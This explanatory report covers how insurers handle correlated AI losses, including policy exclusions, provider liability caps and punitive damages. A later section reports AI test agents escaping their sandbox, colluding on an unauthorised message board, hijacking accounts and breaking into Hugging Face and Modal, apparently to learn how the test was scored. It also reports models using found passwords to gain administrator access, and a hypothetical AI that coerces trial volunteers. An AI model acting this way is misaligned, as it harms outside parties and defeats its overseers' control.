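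1. In an ordinary bad year, the error rate is 2.5%. Each firm has 500 errors above the guaranteed level and receives $5,000, so the insurer pays $1 million.
2. In a much worse year, an update to the underlying foundation model raises the error rate to 20%, and nobody notices. Each firm has 18,000 extra errors, worth $180,000, but the cap reduces this to $100,000. The vendor owes $20 million, of which the insurer pays $15 million.
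3. If monthly reports reveal the fault and the vendor restores the old model after one month, each firm has only 1,500 extra errors. The insurer pays $3 million.

Reporting saves more here than either cap does. But the same update could affect fifty insured vendors, and the insurer would then owe $150 million even if the fault were repaired quickly, compared with $750 million if nobody noticed for a year. Reporting also works only if somebody counts the errors, and an insurer that covers bad advice may not learn of a fault until the lawsuits arrive.

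A premium that rises with use also helps. If a customer starts sending ten times as many documents through the model, the insurer collects more money for the larger exposure. A liability insurer that sets its premium once a year, based on the customer's revenue, might not notice the increase until renewal.

The remaining tool is to exclude failures at the model provider. Trout and colleagues report that AI insurers now exclude large-scale outages at providers, for example, though they don't name the policies. In June 2026, Leung and colleagues predicted that such exclusions would be among the first signs that private insurers can't bear the shared risk. Trout and colleagues' report, published the next month, fits that prediction, although the exclusions may be older than the prediction.

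Trout and colleagues recommend a wider exclusion, for losses from "hallucinations, outages, or systemic defects in the underlying model". This would control accumulation well, but it could remove much of what customers are paying for. Most deployers don't build their own models, so many of the hallucinations in their products probably start in someone else's model. A policy that covered hallucinations except those that start in the foundation model might pay very few claims.

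A narrower exclusion could apply only when a failure affects many companies. Ordinary mistakes would stay covered, but the policy would have to define "many". The insurer also might not know how far a fault had spread until it had paid the first claims.

### Proving what caused the error

The cause of a wrong answer is much harder to establish than an outage at a provider, which is fairly easy to prove because status pages and connection records show when it began and ended.

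Suppose an accounting app gives a customer the wrong tax deadline, and the app's maker has an insurance policy that excludes errors originating in the foundation model. The model may have produced the wrong date on its own. But the maker may also have instructed the model never to express uncertainty, given it last year's tax guide, or let it read a web page with malicious instructions.

To find out, an investigator could put the same question to the foundation model without the app around it. Trout and colleagues also suggest checking the app's instructions, the documents it retrieved and any data its maker used to train the model further. These checks require a record of the question, the instructions, the documents and the exact model version. The investigator can't repeat the test if the provider has withdrawn that version. A web page that misled the model may also have changed or disappeared.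 Trout and colleagues conclude that without such records the exclusion is effectively unenforceable.

Even good records may not settle whether an exclusion applies. Suppose the investigator puts the question to the model alone 100 times and to the complete app 100 times. The model gives the wrong date 30 times and the app 60 times. The app has doubled the error rate, but about half of its errors might have happened anyway. An exclusion for any loss to which the model contributed could then bar the claim, while an exclusion for losses mainly caused by the model would have a roughly even chance of applying.

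Missing records can hurt either the customer or the insurer. Normally a customer has to show that its loss falls within the cover, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion has to show that the exclusion applies. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes three things a company must connect to transfer an AI loss to its insurer: what the system had permission to do, what it did, and a loss that the policy covers. If any of these is missing, the company keeps the loss. But once the company has proved all three, the insurer needs evidence that the foundation model was at fault. The model's provider may hold some of that evidence, and it has no contract with the insurer and little reason to help.

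The exclusion also gives the deployer conflicting incentives. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that when an AI agent causes harm, a business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer set the agent up badly. A deployer with this exclusion would want to blame the model when suing the provider, but its own software when claiming on its policy. Arguing both would be risky, since the provider and the insurer could each use the deployer's words against it.

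The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that companies may be held responsible for harmful AI outputs even when the vendor contributed to the failure. A deployer could therefore owe compensation for a mistake that began in the provider's model, and its AI policy could exclude the loss because the mistake began there.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to require the necessary logs before they sell a policy. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation, which makes sense when the claims are unrelated. But in a shared failure, each claim might be too small to investigate even if the total is enormous. An insurer could investigate a sample and apply the result to the rest, but each deployer could object that its own software was different.

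In the worked example, excluding failures of the shared model cut the premium from $340,000 to about $80,000. If the insurer can't prove that the exclusion applies to one in five of the claims the model caused, it has to pay about 112 claims in a shock year, including 15 that the model didn't cause, at a total cost of $560 million. The premium should then be about $129,000. An insurer that still charged $80,000 would have only about $135 million in premiums and capital, enough to pay 24% of what it owed.

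## Exclusions of AI losses from ordinary business policies

Most companies that use AI have no insurance policy specifically for it. When a model's mistake costs them money, they turn to the liability, property and cyber policies they already hold. Many of these policies neither name nor exclude AI, and insurers call any coverage they provide for AI losses "silent AI" coverage. In 2026 insurers began getting permission to exclude AI from such policies, much as they had earlier excluded cyberattacks.

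### NotPetya and silent cyber

On June 27, 2017, attackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malicious software scrambled data beyond recovery, spread by itself between computers, and soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military the following February.

The American drugmaker Merck put its loss at $1.4 billion. It claimed under "all risks" property policies, which covered damage from any cause they did not exclude, including damage to data. The insurers had priced the policies for risks such as fires and storms, not an attack that disabled tens of thousands of computers. They refused to pay, citing an old exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

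A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, which did not include a cyberattack on a civilian firm that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. The trial judge pointed out that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years and had not changed the wording. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

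In 2019, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to state in each policy whether cyber losses were covered or excluded. According to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, insurers took several years to make the changes across property, marine, liability and financial policies. Much of the cover moved into separate cyber policies.

This let insurers count their cyber exposure, but it did not make the attacks more independent. In 2022 Lloyd's therefore announced a second rule, which required new and renewed standalone cyber policies from March 31, 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or protect itself. Policies still cover a criminal gang's attack on one hospital but might not cover a foreign army's attack on every hospital in the country. Insurers also had to agree with customers on how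 to decide who was behind an attack. That decision can be slow, as it was for NotPetya, which governments took nearly eight months to blame on Russia.

Lloyd's first asked insurers to state which cyber losses they covered, and only later required them to exclude the most extreme ones. With AI, most insurers have started by drafting exclusions that apply to small and large losses alike.

### Verisk's three forms

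The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most US insurers base their general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages someone's property, or commits a "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add exclusions for generative AI. The table is based on Verisk's description of the three main exclusions, as reported by Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

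| Form | What it removes, if it arises out of generative AI | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Harm with no link to generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury | Bodily injury and property damage, even from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate policy part for products and completed work | Harm with no link to generative AI |

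The exclusion forms don't change coverage for most bad advice. General liability policies seldom pay for purely financial losses, so even without the forms they usually wouldn't cover the refund Air Canada's chatbot invented or an app's wrong tax deadline. The forms matter more when generated text leads to physical harm, as could happen if a chatbot drafted a maintenance manual that gave the wrong pressure for a boiler.

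A company whose general liability policy contains CG 40 47 may still have silent coverage under other policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies could cover lost income after an AI system fails. It also suggests that directors' and officers' policies, which cover lawsuits against a company's leaders over how they ran it, could cover investors' claims that a company exaggerated its AI. Jones Day is a law firm that advises policyholders, so it has reason to interpret coverage broadly.

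CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains insurers' concern with the example of a badly calibrated camera system on a production line that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. These losses are correlated, but it isn't clear that CG 40 47 would exclude them, because a system that sorts good parts from bad is not what most people mean by generative AI, though an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

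A second difficulty is the phrase "arising out of," which many American courts take to require only some causal connection, although courts also tend to read unclear exclusions against the insurer. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

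### Berkley, AIG and Great American

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further, with an "absolute" exclusion that covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion applies to all AI, not only generative AI, so a spam filter or a route planner might count. It also applies to anyone's use of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because of a supplier's AI. And because an alleged use is enough, a policyholder could lose cover when a lawsuit wrongly blames AI.

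Berkley wrote an AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh) quotes its text, which excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, including its assessment of threats from competitors that use it. A publisher whose shareholders sue because it failed to warn them about competition from chatbots could therefore have no cover, even if it had never used AI. Claims in which nobody mentions AI are still covered, but they are becoming less common.

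In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. But AIG said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions for now. Having approval in place would let it add them at the next renewal if claims rose, instead of starting an approval process that might take months.

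### Excluding only the widespread event

Chubb's position is the most relevant to shared foundation models. It agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could affect many policyholders at once, according to *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying the Financial Times report. This comes close to excluding correlated losses, much as Lloyd's did for the largest state-backed cyberattacks.

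The effect depends on wording that Tom's Hardware does not quote. If Chubb excludes only events that actually affect many companies, a single company's chatbot error stays covered, but Chubb would have to count the victims to apply the exclusion, which may take months. If it excludes events that could affect many companies, it might be able to refuse claims, without any count, for almost any error that starts in a popular model, because every other user of the model could have met the same error. That could remove most of the coverage customers thought they were buying.

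An insurer might want such a clause because of a risk that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described in the same Financial Times report. He said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not one mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Kalinich did not specify the size of those losses. A thousand claims of $400,000 come to $400 million, which insurers could presumably also pay. A thousand claims of $400 million would come to $400 billion. The shock in the worked example produced about 500 claims of $5 million, or $2.5 billion, which is about six times the loss that Kalinich considered bearable. That would ruin an insurer that had set aside $60 million, but not the industry. His remark is therefore right about individual insurers at fairly modest sums, but about the industry only at much larger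 ones.

Some insurers use caps instead of exclusions. QBE added cover for fines under the EU's AI Act but capped it at 2.5% of the policy limit, Tom's Hardware reports. On a $10 million policy, that is $250,000. A cap this small limits the insurer's total loss from a shared failure almost as well as an exclusion would, while still giving customers some cover. But customers who skim the policy may think they have $10 million of cover for such fines.

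### How far the exclusions had spread by late 2026

In April 2026 The Information reported that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites this figure and adds that more than 60 insurers had filed for exclusions that year.

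The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites this count, but its title is misleading because a filing record isn't a policy. Each record gives an insurer permission to use certain wording in one state. An insurer that filed all six of ISO's generative AI forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia could create 300 records, whether it added an exclusion to every policy it sells or to none.

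Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them. The filing records also miss part of the market, because surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual or difficult risks, generally don't need state approval for their wording. Josh Everdell of the reinsurance broker Howden Re says in its *AI liability in casualty* (2026) that most of the movement towards exclusions is among these insurers.

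Competition has slowed the adoption of AI exclusions. Insurance prices were falling in 2026, and an insurer that excluded AI losses could lose customers to one that did not. Howden Re and Insurance Insider both give this as a reason for insurers' reluctance. The same pressure kept insurers in the worked example from charging for a rare shock.

Most AI exposure was still silent. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies did not address AI, and Howden Re says that most commercial policies don't define it. Any exact percentage would be largely a guess. According to CSIS, a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the market found that insurers collected little data on AI use and often could not tell whether a customer used AI.

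A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover AI losses. Fehling and colleagues note that many professional liability policies may cover only services that natural persons provide, and that some technology policies cover only software the policyholder wrote. An accounting firm that passed on a chatbot's advice could therefore lack coverage under the first kind of policy, and a shop that rented the chatbot could lack it under the second.

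Lawyers expect many disputes over the new wording, but the courts have had little to decide. Lyons still described the coverage fights as "coming" in December 2026, and Howden Re says that no defining precedents have been set yet. This is unsurprising because insurers have been able to use the ISO forms for less than a year, and an injury claim can take several years to reach a judgment. Merck's case lasted more than five years after its insurers refused to pay and ended without a ruling from the state's highest court.

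### Reinsurers and the January 2027 renewals

Insurers renew many of their reinsurance contracts on January 1. If reinsurers excluded AI losses from those contracts, insurers would have to keep the whole risk or pass the exclusion on to their customers. Terrorism cover became scarce in this way after September 11, 2001.

In autumn 2026 there was little sign of reinsurers imposing general AI exclusions. Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026), from the reinsurance broker previously called Guy Carpenter, forecast that reinsurers' capital would grow by 6% in 2026 to $705 billion. Reinsurance premiums had fallen by 7% in the first half of the year. With so much capital available, reinsurers were competing for business and were in a poor position to impose new exclusions. The outlook mentions gaps in how cyber contracts deal with AI and advises insurers to clarify the wording, but it does not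 describe a general AI exclusion. Marsh Re makes its money by arranging reinsurance, so it may be inclined to describe the market as welcoming.

Reinsurance conditions were tighter for US liability than for liability elsewhere, where reinsurers were competing for business. US liability reinsurance would bear the cost of many of the lawsuits after a shared model failure. In Intelligent Insurer's *International casualty competition builds as US caution remains* (2026), Aon's specialists blamed the tighter US conditions on large jury awards and rising litigation costs, not AI.

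Howden Re expects a growing number of insurers to exclude generative AI and AI agents from general liability policies starting on January 1, 2027, which it calls a "natural pivot point". These exclusions would be in insurers' own policies, not in their reinsurance. Final reinsurance terms were not yet public in early December, since the parties often negotiate until the last days of the year.

Marsh Re also advises insurers to check how their reinsurance contracts define an event, which may matter as much as any exclusion. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to $400 million of an insurer's loss from any one event, after the insurer has paid the first $100 million. A faulty model causes 500 claims of $5 million each. If the claims count as one event under the contract, the reinsurer owes the full $400 million. If each company's mistake counts as a separate event, every loss is below $100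 million and the reinsurer owes nothing. An insurer could have reinsurance without any AI exclusion and still bear the whole $2.5 billion.

### Prudent limits or blunt removals?

One argument for the exclusions is that insurers have not collected premiums to cover AI losses. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026, as quoted by CSIS, that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lam argues that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover a customer at all, so excluding AI may keep cover for risks such as fires and falls available.

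CSIS interprets the same events as insurers withdrawing from AI. It argues that insurers have often made new technologies safer by attaching conditions to cover, as they did with fire codes, but are not doing so with AI. As evidence, it reproduces a Geneva Association table, based on work by Aon, that shows whether eight types of policy cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are marked as excluded.

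That table is weak evidence of a retreat. It dates from October 2025 at the latest, before the ISO forms took effect. Many of the exclusions it lists also have nothing to do with AI. For example, a general liability policy wouldn't normally pay for patent infringement even if a human engineer had copied the invention. The table shows that a company needs several policies to cover its AI losses, which was already true of its other losses.

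Brokers make a more practical objection. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer added that when AI is part of an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Cyber losses are easier to identify, because investigators can usually establish that a hacker broke in, whereas a company that uses AI for half its correspondence may not know which letters the AI wrote. A company that lost cyber cover under its property policy could also buy it back in a cyber policy. But Rosanes notes that contractors cannot yet buy replacement AI cover from an admitted insurer (one whose policies state regulators oversee), although specialist AI policies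 exist elsewhere.

A company with several policies may still find that none of them pays for an AI loss. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, and that the exclusions are inconsistent. Fehling and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a professional liability policy excludes the lawsuit over an AI failure and a directors' policy excludes the shareholders' lawsuit that follows.

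A broad exclusion removes coverage for ordinary errors as well as for the shared shock. In the worked example, ordinary errors accounted for $75,000 of each deployer's average annual loss of $100,000, and the shared shock accounted for the other $25,000.

| What the policy excludes | Premium | Average yearly loss left with the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $340,000 | $0 |
| Failures of the shared model | $80,000 | $25,000 |
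| All AI errors | No AI cover to pay for | $100,000 |

Excluding the shared failure cuts the average loss by only a quarter but removes nearly all the need for extra capital. Excluding everything else saves the insurer little capital and gives up business that both sides would want. By the earlier formula, a company worth $10 million would pay up to about $103,000 for cover against ordinary errors alone, which is more than the $80,000 price.

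On these numbers, a narrow exclusion like Chubb's looks far better than a broad one like Berkley's, but it is hard to enforce. If the insurer had to pay one in five of the claims caused by the shared model because it could not prove that the exclusion applied, the premium would have to rise to about $129,000. The customer would gain a little protection against the shock, but that would raise what it was willing to pay to only about $110,000, so it would not buy the policy. A broad exclusion is crude, but the best argument for it is that the insurer does not have to prove where in the system an error began.

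Some critics would prefer that insurers require better practice instead of excluding AI losses. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that insurers make cover conditional on testing, documentation and monitoring, as cyber insurers do. A thousand well-run deployers would still receive the same faulty update from their provider, but if their checks did not share the model's flaw, they could limit the damage, as in the earlier calculation.

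Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group suggests that insurers begin with specific perils and low limits, and widen the cover as they learn. He says in Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility* (2026) that accumulation is "manageable if you can surface it". That is too optimistic for the largest losses, which an insurer could foresee and still be unable to pay. It is reasonable for a portfolio the size of the worked example, because a reinsurer could combine it with nine unrelated catastrophe risks and cover it, including the shock, at an affordable price.

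To offer that price, the reinsurer has to know that the other nine portfolios don't depend on the same model. It can't know this while the insurers it covers have AI losses spread across policies that don't record whether the customer uses AI, or which model. The most useful part of the cyber precedent may therefore be Lloyd's 2019 requirement that insurers state clearly in each policy whether it covers cyber losses. If insurers had to do the same for AI, those that covered AI losses would have a reason to ask which model each customer uses, and customers without cover would know to look for it elsewhere.

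## Insurance for the companies that build the models

A deployer whose policy excludes failures of the foundation model can still try to recover its loss from the model's provider. The biggest providers have far more money than most of their customers, and a provider that had to pay for its model's faults would have more reason to prevent them. But contracts can block most of the claim, and providers have struggled to insure themselves.

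### Tracing a loss back to the provider

In the earlier example, an accounting app's foundation model gives the wrong tax deadline. The app's customers lose a total of $5 million. The app's maker pays the model provider $200,000 a year.

1. The customers sue the app's maker, which owes them $5 million.
2. The maker claims on its AI policy. The insurer refuses, because the policy excludes errors that start in the foundation model.
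3. The maker asks the provider for the money. Their contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, a common term in business software, so the maker gets at most $200,000 and bears the other $4.8 million itself.

Even the $200,000 is doubtful, because software contracts often exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and a provider is unlikely to have promised that its model's answers would be correct.

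The app's maker might hope for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. The best-known indemnities from model providers concern copyright. In 2023, OpenAI promised to pay the costs of business customers who faced copyright claims over its models' output. That promise would not cover a claim over a wrong tax deadline. Anthropic's commercial terms also require customers to indemnify Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*. If the app's customers sued the provider directly, the app's maker could have to pay the provider's legal costs too, depending on which claims a clause like this covered.

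Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, presumably ones it has given to others, when it filed to go public in October 2026. A small deployer probably has to accept the standard contract.

Liability caps also limit what the deployers' insurers can recover. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but the cap still applies. If each of the 500 deployers that claim after the shock in the worked example paid $200,000 a year in fees, the insurer could recover from the provider at most $100 million of the $2.5 billion it paid out.

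Without caps, the provider would owe the full $2.5 billion, and the accumulation risk would move to the provider's insurers. The risk would at least be easier to see in one company's policies than in those of a thousand companies, and the company that could fix the model's faults would also pay for them. Caps make the provider easier to insure by leaving the loss with deployers.

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so an injured stranger can sue the provider for any amount. American courts allow such suits much more readily for injuries and damaged property than for purely financial losses. A provider's largest exposures are therefore likely to be deaths, cyberattacks and copyright claims rather than wrong tax deadlines. Trout and colleagues see the worst AI incidents becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

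### What insurance OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) says another person put the figure much lower, but everyone agreed it was far less than the possible legal claims. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the newspaper that insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". Even $300 million would be only 12% of the shock in the worked example, though it is six times the highest published limit among the AI policies for deployers.

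OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, possibly through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can buy reinsurance, but OpenAI would still bear any loss that the captive did not reinsure, because a captive with one customer collects no premiums from other companies. An industry mutual would let several providers share their losses.

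Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of their books. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company was considering using investors' money for such cases. In May 2026 EconoFact still found it unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic was paying itself. Sellers reports that the October filing confirmed the shortfall in insurance. The case shows how large a claim against a provider can be, but it is weak evidence about cover for model failures, because Anthropic's staff chose how to obtain and use the books and no model had malfunctioned.

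Anthropic also addressed much larger losses in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It said that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026), and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

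Companies have good reason to list every possible risk in such filings, since shareholders may later sue over one that was left out. Anthropic was unusually thorough. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's at its IPO, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The insurance warning also gives no dollar figure. It is consistent with Trout and colleagues' rough $50 billion ceiling for private cover but is not independent evidence for it.

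Anthropic could pay victims far more from its own money than from any policy it is likely to hold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the cover that OpenAI reportedly bought. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Mills notes that some of these contracts require minimum payments however little Anthropic uses. After a catastrophe that drove away its customers, Anthropic might owe its suppliers and its victims at the same time. If the victims were owed $500 billion, $131 billion would pay them 26 cents on the dollar. If suppliers had equally ranked claims for another $200 billion, everyone would get about 19 cents.

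### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said two of its models had got out of their testing environment and reached Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

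Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* that the same models also got into a customer's account at the cloud platform Modal. Satter and Seetharaman (2026) report in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for weaknesses as early as May, before the July attack.

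Unlike the app's maker, Hugging Face had not bought the model that caused its loss, so no cap limits what it can recover from OpenAI unless some other contract between the companies applies. If Hugging Face has cyber insurance, its insurer would probably treat the attack as an ordinary hack, pay for the damage and then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

Cyber insurers could therefore end up paying for AI accidents at companies they don't insure. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, described the break-in as a wake-up call for cyber insurers. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is known to have made an insurance claim over it, so the case has not yet tested any policy.

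### Can a foreseeable event be an accident?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI had called the hack inadvertent and "unprecedented" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026).

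An insured loss should happen by chance, but a foreseeable loss can still be accidental, so the state's allegation does not put the break-in outside insurance. A driver who reads a text message at the wheel can foresee a crash, and the car insurer still pays for the damage to the other car. Liability insurance exists largely to cover negligence, which usually means failing to guard against a foreseeable harm. Cover is in doubt when the policyholder intended the harm or was practically certain it would happen. California's insurance code makes a similar distinction, barring cover for a policyholder's wilful acts but not for its negligence.

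The May events may therefore matter more to an insurer than the word "foreseeable". If OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were hijacking accounts, and kept running tests with the same safeguards, an insurer could argue that OpenAI expected the July attack. That argument would be much weaker if staff discovered the earlier activity only when they searched their records after the July attack. An insurer might also object if OpenAI knew about the hijacked accounts when it bought or renewed a policy and did not mention them.

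The harder question is whose intentions count. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers deliberately, since hundreds of them worked on the attack. But cover under a liability policy generally depends on what the policyholder expected or intended. An employer can often keep its cover if an employee secretly commits a crime, and a court might treat a disobedient agent the same way. An insurer could argue that an agent is a tool, and that OpenAI had deliberately set these tools to practise hacking. Policies would be clearer if they stated whether an agent's deliberate act counts as the policyholder's.

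OpenAI might have to pay part of any judgment itself, even if its insurer accepted that the break-in was an accident. California bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the state sues under its unfair competition law. Such a rule preserves the deterrent, but it can leave a provider uninsured for much of what a government might demand.

In its filing, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

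An insurer that covered both companies could no longer assume that their testing accidents were unrelated. Any provider would also find it hard to call the next break-in unprecedented. Still, these accidents are among the easier provider risks to insure, because the provider controls the test, an insurer can require it to cut the agents off from outside networks, and repeated small incidents would supply some claims data. Rare, extreme losses are harder to insure, since a more capable model that escaped in the same way could do far more damage.

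### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company has too little reason to prevent accidents, because it ignores any harm beyond what it can pay. It also has too little reason to buy insurance.

A hypothetical provider has $100 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the provider can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $3 billion a year and halves the chance of catastrophe would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the provider only $500 million. A provider that cared only about its own money would not pay for it.

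Even if some insurer could offer full insurance, it would cost at least $10 billion a year and protect the owners from an expected loss of $1 billion, so they would turn it down. Limited liability had the same effect on the seven insurers in the earlier example, which stayed out of a safer pool.

Insurance can sometimes correct a company's incentives. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who fireproofs a house, which also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves on claims from every house, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. The comparison should hold best for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim was not a customer and so could not punish the provider by switching to a rival.

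But an insurer pays for losses only up to its policy limit. With a limit of $300 million, the hypothetical provider's insurer would expect to pay $3 million a year for the catastrophe, and the safety measure would save it $1.5 million. The insurer would have even less reason than the provider to want the measure. It might still insist on cheap precautions, or on ones that also prevent many small claims.

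Real providers care about more than their own money. Their staff would live through the catastrophe too, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay or cancel the release of a model that needed more testing, and warned them that this could hurt its competitive position. A provider that takes more care than its liability requires may therefore lose business to one that doesn't.

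### Punitive damages after near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of Trout's co-authors, proposed a way to make providers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Plaintiffs can't collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the provider or destroys the courts, but they can after a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in those smaller cases to reflect the larger harm the provider risked. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement.

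In one of his examples, an AI system can't find enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Ordinary damages would compensate those people for their injuries, but the developer would not have to pay for the chance that a system that would do this might have done something much worse.

Suppose the invented provider also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The provider's expected payments for the catastrophe are $9 billion a year too low. Punitive damages of $90 billion after each near miss would make up the difference, since 10% of $90 billion is $9 billion. If the safety measure halves the chance of both events, it now saves the provider about $5 billion a year, so the provider will spend the $3 billion.

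This works only if preventing near misses also prevents catastrophes. Otherwise the provider might spend its money on suppressing small, visible failures. Weil proposes concentrating the damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a good candidate, because keeping agents inside a test environment would help against both minor and major intrusions.

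A court would still have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Judges would have no more historical data than insurers do, and less training in probability. If a failure had a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $100 million. At 0.1%, it would be $1 billion.

Constitutional law is another barrier. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. Nine times the $10 million of compensation in the example is $90 million, a thousandth of the punitive damages required. The court has sometimes taken potential harm into account, and in 1993 it upheld $10 million of punitive damages in a case with $19,000 of actual damages. But Weil's approach could require a ratio of 9,000 to 1.

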